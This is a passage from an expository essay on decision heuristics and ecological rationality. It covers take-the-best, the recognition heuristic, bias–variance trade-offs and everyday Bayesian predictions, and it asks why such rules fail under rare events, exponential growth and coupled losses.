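# When everyday decision rules fail: heuristics in rare, fast-growing and globally coupled risks

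## What it means for a decision rule to fit its environment

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses a little of the available information and ignores the rest. People use heuristics to judge distances, guess how common something is or decide whom to trust, mostly without noticing that they are following a rule. Many heuristics produce predictable errors, but many also work very well for most people, most of the time. The idea of *ecological rationality* explains both facts. A rule succeeds because it fits a particular environment, and it can fail in another that it doesn't fit.

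*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) introduces heuristics with the example of judging distance by eye. People treat a sharp outline as a sign that an object is near and a blurred one as a sign that it is far. They are usually right, because we see distant objects through more air, which blurs them. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on unusually clear days. On such a clear day, a walker who expects to reach a ridge in an hour may need three. She is using the same rule that served her all summer, but the air has changed. The rule depended on roughly constant visibility, and she had no reason to know that until visibility changed.

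### Simon's two blades

The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* in 1957, as an alternative to the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. That agent lists every possible outcome of each option and gives each outcome a probability p and a utility u, a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …. If utility is measured in euros, a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, so the agent takes it.

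That is easy with two outcomes and known odds, but Simon argued that real choices seldom look like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats his example of chess, where a full calculation would run through more positions than there are molecules in the universe, even though the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Simon proposed that people *satisfice* instead, meaning that they look at options one after another and take the first that reaches an aspiration level, a threshold for what is good enough. A driver who wants to park within five minutes' walk of the theatre takes the first space she finds inside that radius, without needing a list of spaces or any probabilities.

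The driver's rule works because spaces turn up at a fairly steady rate. On the night of a big concert, the same threshold keeps her circling. Simon wrote in 1956 that the environments of living things "possess properties that permit further simplification" of how they choose (quoted in Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). He compared the individual's computing power and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and decisions go badly when the blades do not match (Todd, Fiddick and Krauss, 2000, *Ecological rationality and its contents*). For Simon, the environment could include features of the organism itself. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he observed that an organism's top speed, or the limits on its capacity to calculate, may be among the things that a choice has to take as given.

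Many economists read bounded rationality differently from Simon, as ordinary maximising that also takes into account the time and effort of thinking. On that reading, it is enough that people behave *as if* they solved this larger problem. Simon wanted to know the actual procedure: what a person looks at, when she stops looking, and how she then decides. His version is more useful for studying unusual conditions, because two procedures can produce identical choices for years and then different ones the first time conditions change. A model that records only the choices cannot predict that divergence.

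### Brunswik and the sampling of situations

If a decision rule's success depends on the environment, an experimenter has to say which environment the experiment represents. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist trained in Vienna, made this a requirement of experimental method. The usual experiment, which he called systematic design, isolates one or a few variables and holds the others constant. Brunswik thought this destroyed the thing under study. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a standard test of size judgement in which every object is the same distance from the observer, so a bigger object always casts a bigger image on the retina. Outside the laboratory, a distant lorry and a nearby toy can cast the same size of image, and the skill people actually have is telling them apart. More elaborate experiments have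 the opposite problem. They cross every level of one variable with every level of another, so combinations that never occur in life appear as often as common ones.

The natural correlations matter because people use them. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge who must guess whether a defendant will abscond on bail. The judge relies on cues, which are observable signs such as the defendant's age, the offence and any ties to the community. No cue is certain, but the cues are correlated to some extent, so a judge who lacks one can use another. An experimenter who varies the cues independently removes the correlations that make this substitution work.

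Brunswik's alternative was *representative design*, in which researchers draw situations at random from the environment they want to generalise about. In his 1944 study, an experimenter followed one student through her daily routine for four weeks. At random moments he stopped her and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, then gave his own estimate and measured it. He did this in 180 situations. Most psychologists would do nearly the opposite, testing many people in few situations. Brunswik complained that his colleagues applied a double standard, because they worried about their sample of people but generalised freely from whatever tasks they had at hand. Dhami and colleagues add that psychologists seldom sample people at random either, and mostly use students. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) says that results carry over only to the kinds of objects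 and circumstances that the researcher sampled. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) applies the same point to economists who test their theories in abstract settings.

The method can miss rare dangers. If a condition holds in one waking moment out of a thousand, the chance that 180 random moments include none of it is 0.999^180, or about 84 percent. A rule could fail every time in that condition without the study recording a single failure. Brunswik warned experimenters against oversampling improbable situations, which was sensible for describing everyday competence. But a flood planner needs to know how people judge during floods, and so has to sample floods on purpose.

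### Two research programmes

In 1967 Peterson and Beach reviewed the experiments and concluded that probability theory was a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spent the following decade overturning that conclusion, in work that became known as the *heuristics-and-biases* programme. They gave people problems that had a correct answer according to logic or probability theory, and measured how far their responses differed from it. One problem concerns a taxi in a hit-and-run accident. In the city 85 percent of taxis are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness says that the taxi was Blue, and tests show that he identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time. Participants had to estimate the probability that the taxi was Blue.

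Most people answer 80 percent, but the correct answer is about 41 percent. In 100 such accidents, with taxis involved in proportion to their numbers, the witness would correctly report 12 of the 15 Blue taxis as Blue and wrongly report 17 of the 85 Green ones as Blue, so only 12 of the 29 taxis reported as Blue would be Blue. People rely on the witness and neglect the base rate, the proportion of each colour in the city. Kahneman later described the purpose of this work with Tversky as mapping bounded rationality by charting the systematic gaps between people's actual beliefs and choices and the optimal ones (quoted in Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023, *Ecological rationality and economics*).

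Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues built the rival *ecological-rationality* programme. They define each heuristic as an explicit procedure, with rules for searching, stopping and deciding, and then count how often it gives the right answer about real things, such as which of two German cities is larger. Their best-known heuristic, take-the-best, decides by the single most valid cue that tells the two options apart. Todd and colleagues admit that simple heuristics are "often wrong, and often in systematic ways". They ask whether a method with more information and computation would have been wrong less often, and in many of their tests such a method was no more accurate.

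Researchers also repeated earlier experiments with changes to how the problems were presented. Tversky and Kahneman had found that people rate two descriptions of a woman as more probable together than one of them alone, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that asking which was more *frequent* instead of more probable cut the share of participants making this error from 77 percent to 27 percent. In another replication, participants drew the cases blindly from an urn, so they could see that the sampling was random, and base-rate neglect disappeared. A good part of the original error therefore came from the way the researchers put the question, but not all of it, since 27 percent of participants still made the impossible judgement when asked about frequency.

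The two camps are closer than their disputes suggest. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", and later argued that the dispute was about terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes a real disagreement about which standard a judgement should meet. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who favour the ecological side, cite evidence that the more pessimistic view of human reasoning emerged as experiments shifted from tasks in which people learned the odds by experience to tasks in which they read them. They also cite with approval the economist Vernon Smith's remark that there had been too much fishing in the tail ends of human behaviour. This is a fair criticism of studies of everyday competence, but research on catastrophes has to examine the tails.

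### Why a good mind might look biased

Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, sort the evidence of bias by its cause. They write as evolutionary psychologists and start from the premise that natural selection is unlikely to have left the mind badly muddled. Their classes overlap, as they say, but the distinctions are useful:

- **Heuristics** work well in most circumstances and have built-in limits. Haselton and colleagues place the hindsight bias here. People who have learned how something turned out remember their own forecast as closer to the outcome than it was, because a memory that updates itself with new information overwrites the old estimate.
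- **Error management effects** are biases towards whichever mistake has been cheaper over evolutionary history. Listeners hear a rising tone as changing faster than an equivalent falling one, and so expect an approaching object a little too early.
- **Experimental artefacts** arise when researchers pose a problem in an unnatural form or mark it by a doubtful standard. Some cases of base-rate neglect belong here, on this account.

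They allow for design flaws, such as the blind spot in each eye, but expect few of them. They say most psychologists lean the other way and read an error as a defect. The classification does not settle which view is right, but it suggests how each kind of bias would behave in unfamiliar conditions. A heuristic should fail when the regularity it relies on disappears. An error management bias should become harmful when the relative severity of the two mistakes changes. An artefact should vanish once someone puts the problem in a natural form, but that is reassuring only where such a form exists. People living below a dam see the chance of its failure stated as a small probability, and better experimental design cannot give them a series of dam failures to learn from.

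The environment that a rule fits may no longer exist. Haselton and colleagues discuss a computer game in which players gathered items from patches and had to decide when to leave one patch for the next. In some versions the items lay in clumps, with a few rich patches and many poor ones, and in others they were spread evenly or scattered at random. In every version, players used leaving rules that suit clumps. Those rules can look mistaken when the items are not clumped, but they suit the wild, where plants and animals mostly do occur in clumps, and people lived by hunting and gathering for about 99 percent of human history. Haselton and colleagues therefore call the behaviour *evolutionarily* rational. They reserve *ecologically* rational for a fit between a rule and the structure of the environment at hand, and use *adaptive rationality* to cover both. Evolutionary rationality is harder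 to check, because researchers have to reconstruct the landscape of the distant past from indirect evidence, whereas an experimenter knows exactly how the items in a game are laid out.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers use at least three standards for a good judgement. *Coherence* means agreement with logic or another formal model. *Accuracy* means agreement with the facts, and its technical name is correspondence (Dunwoody, 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*). *Practical success* means reaching a goal. Dunwoody (2009) adds this third standard, called pragmatism, in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, and recommends that researchers consider all three.

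A belief can meet one of the standards of coherence, accuracy and practical success while failing another. A forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain and a 60 percent chance of no rain is incoherent. One who gives a 10 percent chance of rain and a 90 percent chance of no rain every day, in a town where it rains every other day, is coherent but inaccurate. A man in that town who carries an umbrella every day because he is sure it will rain is wrong half the time, but he stays dry. Practical success also depends on the goal. For Haselton and colleagues, the goal is survival and reproduction, and truth matters only so far as it helps. Their example is the belief that one's partner is the most amazing person in the world, which can hardly be true of everybody's partner but may hold a couple together. Most people today have aims besides leaving descendants, so a belief can succeed by the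 evolutionary standard without serving the believer's own goals. Philosophers and psychologists also dispute which standard should determine whether someone is irrational.

Accuracy can also mislead, though it looks like the safest of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with credit-card fraud, which affects fewer than 3 percent of transactions. Suppose 250 transactions in 10,000 are fraudulent and a clerk approves them all. The clerk is right 97.5 percent of the time but catches no fraud. The better measure here is recall, the share of actual frauds that the clerk flags, which is zero. Any rule that always predicts normal conditions will likewise have high accuracy for as long as conditions stay normal.

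### Rare events, fast growth and coupled losses

People learn or inherit rules that suit the *natural statistics* of their environment, meaning the frequencies, sizes, trends and correlations they ordinarily meet. When these statistics change, the same rule can begin to fail. Todd and colleagues allow for this, noting that the conclusions of practical reasoning "may fail in abnormal circumstances". Three kinds of abnormal circumstance matter most for large risks.

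A *rare event* is one so improbable that most people have never experienced it. If a damaging earthquake has a 1 percent chance of striking a town in any year, someone who has lived there for twenty years has an 82 percent chance of never having felt one. She could remember those years accurately and still conclude from them that the town doesn't get damaging earthquakes.

*Fast growth* here means growth by a constant multiple, so each increase is larger than the one before. An infection with 100 cases that doubles every three days reaches 102,400 cases after thirty days. Someone who saw 100 new cases in the first three days and expected another 100 every three days would have prepared for 1,100.

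*Coupled losses* strike many people or systems together, through a common cause or through contagion. If 1,000 houses each have a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, independently of the others, about ten burn in an average year, and the number is between 3 and 20 in nearly every year. If the same houses stand on one flood plain, and a flood that would destroy them all has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the average loss is still ten houses a year. But the loss is zero in most years and 1,000 in a flood year, when neighbours cannot take one another in because they have all lost their homes.

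## How simple cue-based rules exploit ordinary regularities

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested take-the-best on pairs drawn from the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. The task was to pick the larger city in each pair using nine yes-or-no cues, including whether a city has a football team in the top division, is a state capital or has a university.

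### Take-the-best, step by step

A person who has heard of both cities proceeds as follows:

1. *Search.* She starts with the most valid cue and tries to recall whether each city has that feature.
2. *Stop.* If one city has the feature and the other lacks it, or she doesn't know whether the other has it, she stops searching. Otherwise she moves on to the next most valid cue.
3. *Decide.* She chooses the city with the feature. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

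The validity of a cue is v = R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city and W is the number in which it points to the smaller one. A cue applies only to pairs in which exactly one city has the feature. When exactly one of two cities has a top-division football team, that city is the larger one 87 times in 100, so v = 87/(87 + 13) = 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1, since Berlin is the largest city, but this cue applies to only the 2 percent of pairs that include Berlin. Having once hosted an exposition has a validity of 0.91 and applies to a quarter of all pairs. The weakest cue, whether a city was in East Germany, has a validity of 0.51, hardly better than a coin toss.

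One example is deciding whether Dortmund or Bochum has more inhabitants. Neither is the national capital, so the first cue doesn't help. Dortmund had hosted an exposition and Bochum had not, so the search ends there and the answer is Dortmund. This is correct, since Dortmund has about 599,000 inhabitants and Bochum about 396,000.

The same cue gives the wrong answer for Leipzig and Bremen. Leipzig had hosted an exposition and Bremen had not, but Bremen was larger by about 40,000 people. Bremen also had a top-division football team and was a state capital, while the data list neither for Leipzig. Both are fairly good cues, but a person using take-the-best would never have considered them. Psychologists call such a rule *non-compensatory* because no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one.

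### Twenty contests with regression

The standard statistical alternative is multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits past data and adds up the weighted cues. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 real problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, mortality in American cities and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. The problems had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, according to *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008). One problem was to judge which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness. The researchers used a random half of 50 cities to rank the cues or set the weights, then tested each method on the other half.

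They also entered two other simple rules. Equal weighting counts the cues for and against each option, giving every cue the same weight. Minimalist works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. The averages over all 20 problems come from *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000). "Fitting" is the share of correct answers on the data used to set up the method, and "prediction" is the share on new cases.

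| Method | Average number of cues used | Fitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the original data, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases, while that of take-the-best fell by four. This left take-the-best ahead by three points in prediction, a small lead, but it used less than a third as many cues. Even Minimalist, which doesn't require knowing which cues are good, came within three points of regression.

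The result has limits. In the homelessness problem, the researchers reduced five numerical cues, such as the unemployment rate, to "above the median" or "below the median", which discarded detail that a regression could have used. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that take-the-best came within three percentage points of a Bayesian network, a method that estimates how the cues depend on one another, but did not beat it. The network took days of computing time. On problems like these, take-the-best is therefore about as accurate as methods that need much more computation, but those methods may still do better with a fast computer and plenty of data.

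Simple rules can also work where mistakes can be fatal. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a decision tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues built for heart-attack patients arriving at hospital. A doctor asks at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure has been below 91 is classified as high risk. Of the others, those under 62.5 years old are classified as low risk. The remaining patients are high risk if they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, and low risk if they don't. The tree classified patients more accurately than some methods that used up to 19 measurements. It is simple to use, but finding good questions and cut-off points can take a lot of data and computation.

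### Why ignoring information can help

One reason is how quickly the cues decline in importance. Suppose a correct formula gives three cues the weights 4, 2 and 1. If city A has only the first feature and city B has the other two, A wins by 4 to 3. Take-the-best also chooses A. The two methods agree on every other pair too, because each weight is larger than all the later ones put together, so there is no need to add up the cues. If the weights were 3, 2 and 2, B would win by 4 to 3 and take-the-best would wrongly choose A.

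Gigerenzer and colleagues state a theorem that no linear model can predict more accurately than take-the-best when each cue's weight exceeds the sum of the weights after it. They found such weights in 4 of the 20 problems, so something else must explain most of take-the-best's success.

Which rule is more accurate also depends on the number of cues. Telling N objects apart with yes-or-no cues takes at least log₂N cues, or three for eight objects. With no more cues than that, take-the-best usually beats equal weighting, at least in sets of fewer than 1,000 objects. When there are many cues, equal weighting does better, and it would make no mistakes if someone could count every possible cue that is right more often than wrong.

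The more general reason concerns error in prediction. When a method estimates a quantity, statisticians divide its average squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far the method's estimates are off on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* is how much the estimates vary from one sample to another. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method could predict from the cues. Collins explains in *Model complexity* that equal weighting is biased because the cues are not equally important, but that chance features of the data affect it less than they affect regression.

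Suppose an analyst predicts drop-out rates from a small sample of schools. Her simple method has a bias of 4 points and a variance of 4, while her flexible method has no bias but a variance of 36. With noise of 10, the expected squared error is 16 + 4 + 10 = 30 for the simple method and 0 + 36 + 10 = 46 for the flexible one. If she collects four times as much data, each variance falls to about a quarter. The errors become about 16 + 1 + 10 = 27 and 0 + 9 + 10 = 19, so the flexible method is now more accurate. This formula is exact for estimates of quantities. The error in choices between two options doesn't divide as neatly, but the same trade-off exists.

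Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best outperforms more complex methods most clearly when the learning sample is small. A simple method also worked better for ordering the cues. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and a computer can find the order that gives the most correct answers for half of the German cities. On the other half, that order did worse than simply ranking the cues by validity, because it fitted accidents of the first half.

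In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) use the bias–variance trade-off to dispute the common view that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy. Hertwig and colleagues conclude more broadly that greater uncertainty favours simple rules, other things being equal. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives a related result mathematically, showing that an idealised reasoner should use fewer cues as she becomes less sure how far to trust her existing beliefs.

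These tests cannot show that simple rules are safest when conditions change, because the old and new cases came from the same set of cities or schools and the cues meant the same thing in both. Low variance protects against an unlucky sample of the past, which is a different problem from a future in which the cues mean something else. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the most important cues also tend to last. For example, April brings showers to northern countries year after year, whereas May flowers depend on temperature, seeds and insects, which vary more. Their argument is plausible for mild changes, but evidence about larger ones has to come from fields where conditions did change, such as finance and epidemics.

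### When knowing fewer names helps

The *recognition heuristic* uses even less information than take-the-best. If a person recognises only one of two objects, she infers that it ranks higher on the scale in question, such as size. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego. All the Germans did, although about half of them had never heard of San Antonio.

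The rule works because people hear more about big cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted how many *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioned each large German city over more than twelve years. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with a city's population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised its name. Recognition was more closely related to newspaper coverage than to population. For example, Essen and Dortmund are large but received little coverage, and few of the Chicago residents recognised them.

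How well the rule does depends on three numbers. The *recognition validity*, α, is the share of correct answers when a person recognises exactly one of the two objects and chooses it. The *knowledge validity*, β, is her share of correct answers when she recognises both and has to use what else she knows. The third number is n, how many of the N objects she recognises. If she guesses whenever she recognises neither, her expected share of correct answers over all possible pairs is

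f(n) = 2(n/N)((N − n)/(N − 1))α + ((N − n)/N)((N − n − 1)/(N − 1))½ + (n/N)((n − 1)/(N − 1))β

The formula's three terms cover pairs in which a person recognises one object, neither or both. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate it with three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of the cities, so she guesses every time and gets 50 percent right. The eldest has heard of all 100 and has a knowledge validity of 0.6, so she gets 60 percent right.

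The middle sister has heard of 50 of the 100 cities. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 contain one city she knows and one she doesn't, 1,225 contain two she doesn't know, and 1,225 contain two she knows. With a recognition validity of 0.8 and the same knowledge validity as her elder sister, she can expect 2,000 + 612.5 + 735 = 3,347.5 correct answers, or about 68 percent, which is more than the sister who knows every name can expect.

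Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a *less-is-more effect*. It occurs whenever α is greater than β and both stay constant as a person learns more names. The middle sister's accuracy would rise very slightly if she learned roughly ten more names, then fall with each new name after that, because she would have fewer chances to use recognition.

If fame had nothing to do with size, the recognition validity would be 0.5. The middle sister would then expect 1,250 + 612.5 + 735 = 2,597.5 correct answers, about 52 percent, and her elder sister would beat her. She would know the same names and use the same rule as before, but she would lose her advantage because it depended on people talking more about big cities. Take-the-best also depends on its cues staying valid.

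The less-is-more effect is small in real people. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the 22 largest cities in the United States and the 22 largest in Germany. The students got 71.1 percent right for American cities and 71.4 percent for German ones. Their doing as well on German cities as on American ones is surprising, but a difference of 0.3 points is too small to count as much of a benefit from knowing less. Definite knowledge works against the effect, since anyone who knows the three largest American cities in order can answer many of the questions without inference.

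Forgetting may help to keep recognition useful. *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata, 2008) describes a computer model of memory that was exposed to German city names about as often as they appeared in the newspaper. Its answers were most accurate when it forgot at a moderate rate. Recognition could seldom distinguish between two cities if the model forgot nothing and eventually recognised every city, or if it forgot too fast and recognised almost none.

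Psychologists disagree about whether people rely on recognition alone. In one of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, 21 students learned that German cities with top-division football teams are usually larger than those without. They then chose the larger city from a series of pairs. In the critical pairs, they recognised one city but had learned that it had no such team, and they had never heard of the other. The football cue favoured the unknown city, yet the students chose the recognised one in 273 of 296 cases. Gaissmaier and colleagues note that other researchers see recognition as one important cue among several.

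In the football experiment, the researchers chose the critical pairs so that the unrecognized city was larger in half of them, which meant that recognition alone would do no better than chance. The students still relied on recognition for those pairs.

### When the match breaks

A cue can *reverse*, so that it points to the wrong answer most of the time. Suppose that the main road out of a town is faster than the back road on 90 of 100 ordinary mornings. A driver who knows this can choose the main road without checking any other cue. In an evacuation, everyone takes the main road, and it is faster in only 10 cases out of 100. If she still follows her usual cue, she will do much worse than if she tossed a coin. A radio report of a ten-kilometre queue might have warned her, but take-the-best ends the search before she gets to it. If she had weighed several cues equally, the cues that still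 worked could have outweighed the reversed one.

The link between recognition and size can also reverse. Chernobyl is a small town known worldwide because a reactor exploded nearby. If most famous places were famous for similar reasons, the recognition validity might fall to 0.2, and the middle sister would get about 37 percent of her answers right, well below what she would get by guessing. If she knew about the reversal, she could choose the name she didn't recognise, but the rule itself gives no sign of it.

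An unrepresentative set of cases can make a rule look better or worse than it is. The San Diego question suited the Germans, but a test that asked only whether Bonn or Essen is larger would have made the same rule look unreliable. Many of the Chicago students thought Bonn was the largest city in Germany, when it was the 23rd largest and less than half the size of Essen. The order of the questions can also matter. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-last, which starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. In their first test, they compared the largest city with all the others, then did the same with the second largest, and so on. Take-the-last beat every competitor by about ten percentage points, because a cue that had just pointed to the larger city was likely to do so again. The advantage disappeared when they put the pairs in random order.

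A high share of right answers can also hide the errors that matter, as it did for the clerk who approved every card transaction. Bullock and Todd (1999), in *Made to Measure*, imagine two professors who advise students on job offers. One judges 80 percent of all possible pairs of universities correctly and the other 70 percent. The less accurate professor may still be the better adviser if the other's mistakes fall on the most common or most important choices. Suppose 20 choices in 100 are important, and a mistake in one of them does ten times as much harm as a mistake in a trivial one. A professor who gets only those 20 wrong does 200 units of harm, while one who gets 30 trivial choices wrong does 30. Take-the-best's average of 71 percent also counts every pair once, however much harm a mistake would do.

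Other people can also manipulate a cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point to the clothing company Benetton, whose advertisements made its name known without describing its products. A shopper who takes a familiar name as a sign of quality is relying on a cue that the seller paid for. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that simple rules will generally fail where others can respond to them: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig and colleagues reply that opponents are hard to predict, and that uncertainty favours simple rules. They draw on a computer tournament in which strategies competed in games played only once. But advertisers and fraudsters can study a rule and prepare for it, which opponents in such games have no chance to do.

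Goldstein and Gigerenzer found some direct evidence in an experiment that showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities and tested them over four weeks. In the last session, participants had to pick the larger of two cities, one they had seen only in the experiment and one that was new to them. They picked the city from the experiment 74 percent of the time, although they had learned nothing about it except its name. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8 to 71.3 percent. The group was small, and chance alone would produce a fall that large about 4 percent of the time. The preference for repeated names is the stronger result and is easier for others to exploit.

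*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) extends this idea to false news by modelling a reader who judges whether a claim is true. She sorts sources into rough categories such as "dodgy", thinks only to a limited depth about why a speaker might be saying something, and compares the claim with a few remembered examples. Emotional, recent and often-repeated examples come to mind more easily, so anyone who repeats a falsehood can change which examples she uses. Madhyastha writes that heuristics suited to ordinary information usually fail in a "polluted information ecology", one designed to make false claims look credible.

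Madhyastha calls this model work in progress. The tests compared its judgements with fact-checkers' verdicts on thousands of published claims and did not measure what real people believed. Rough categories for sources helped, since the correlation between the model's beliefs and the verdicts fell from 0.53 to 0.46 when Madhyastha removed that simplification. Removing the limited sample of memorable examples made almost no difference. On claims that a text attributed to somebody, the simulated reader that performed worst took account of the attribution but did not consider why the speaker would make the claim. It treated the speaker's word as weak evidence and did worse than a reader that ignored the speaker altogether.

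## Expectations drawn from ordinary frequencies

People often have to estimate a quantity with almost no evidence, such as how long a stranger will live or how much damage a storm will do. They base the estimate on what they have usually encountered. Statisticians call this expectation a *prior*, the probability a person gives to each possible answer before looking at the evidence. For many everyday quantities, people's priors closely match how often each value actually occurs. Their priors are much less reliable for quantities whose largest values lie outside anyone's experience.

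### Predicting a total from one number

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from single numbers. For example, students predicted how much a film would take altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem was if a friend had quoted line 5. Each student answered five questions on different subjects, and the starting numbers varied between students. The students were asked to answer intuitively, without complicated calculations.

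The researchers then compared the median answer, the one in the middle, with the answer of an ideal statistician who knew the true distribution. They got the true distributions from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems. The statistician uses Bayes's rule:

p(T | t) ∝ p(t | T) × p(T)

Here t is the amount so far, T is the total, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(T), is how common each total is, and p(t | T) is the chance of coming across the thing at t if its total is T. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people are equally likely to come across it at any point, so p(t | T) is 1/T when T is at least t and zero otherwise. The best guess is the median of the resulting distribution.

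That guess depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve, in which most values lie close to the average. The average is about 75 years and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 16. For a man of 18, 39 or 51, the best guess of life span is therefore about 75. A man of 75 will probably live several more years, and a man of 96 very few.

Film takings follow a power law, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T^−g. Most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones. The best guess then takes three steps:

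1. Multiply the prior, T^−g, by 1/T. The result is proportional to T^−(g+1) for totals of at least t.
2. Work out how much of this probability lies above some value x. The share is (t/x)^g.
3. Find the x for which the share is one half. If (t/x)^g = ½, then x = t × 2^(1/g).

With a power-law prior, the best guess for the total is a fixed multiple of the amount so far. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7. A film that has grossed $6 million so far should end up with about $9 million, and one that has grossed $40 million with about $60 million. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that this rule would work badly for human life spans. It would predict that a 10-year-old girl will live to 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather to 112.

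The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poem lengths and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives. They were also close for cake-baking times, which follow no simple curve. Nobody was sure how long people really wait on hold, so the researchers inferred the distribution from the students' answers. A power law with a g of 2.43 fitted best, which means someone who has waited 3 minutes expects to wait about 4 minutes in all.

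Marriages produced no usable result, because 52 percent of the students said that the marriage would last forever. The students' predictions failed most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs. These reigns follow a lopsided curve with a fairly thin tail, for which the best guess of the total is the time so far plus a constant. The students had the right shape of curve but overestimated its scale, so they added too much. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. For a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years, the formula gives a total of about 17 years with the true distribution and 23 with the one the students believed in. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that students had modern monarchs in mind and didn't allow enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

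These results count against the view that people neglect prior probabilities whenever they judge by intuition, but they are results about groups. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in their own *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, ask whether individuals have this knowledge or whether it appears only when their answers are combined. Suppose each student remembered how old one relative was when he died and gave that age. The median predicted lifespan for an 18-year-old would still be close to 75, although half of the students' answers would be more than ten years away from it. One or two remembered cases also give a person very little information about the extremes.

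Even a perfect median doesn't show how far above it the outcome could be. For the film that has taken $40 million, the median predicted total is $60 million, but the mean is about $96 million, and there is a 2 percent chance that the film will pass $400 million. Someone could give the ideal answer to every survey question without knowing this. That hardly matters to a filmgoer, but it would matter a great deal to someone preparing for an epidemic.

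Most things people learn about lack records like those for films. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* by using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. They had it generate roughly 10,000 problems in which one quantity predicts another, such as a person's weight from the calories they eat. About 75 percent of the relationships were straight lines, 12 percent were exponential, 7 percent were quadratic and 6 percent rose and fell in cycles. Most of the straight lines sloped upwards and passed close to zero.

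Jagadish and colleagues then trained a neural network on these problems until it could learn a new relationship from a few examples. The same kinds of relationship were easy or hard for the network as for people. Like people, it also underestimated values beyond the range of its examples. In one comparison, people had drawn the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. The network matched their drawings better than a similar network with a hand-designed prior did. Its average squared error was 0.017 against 0.026 within the range of the points, and 0.022 against 0.042 beyond it. The same method also did well in experiments on categorization and decision-making, 15 experiments in all.

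The weak point is the environment, because a language model's problems reflect what people write about, which may differ from what they encounter. The researchers checked the problems against real data sets, but those contain only relationships that somebody found interesting enough to record. Brunswik's method of stopping a student at random moments would be a stricter test.

### Expecting things to come in clumps

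People also have expectations about the order of events. Someone who has just caught a fish will usually cast again in the same place. Many basketball fans believe in the *hot hand*, that a player who has just scored is more likely to make the next shot. A 1985 analysis found no such effect, and psychologists took the belief as a standard example of seeing patterns in randomness.

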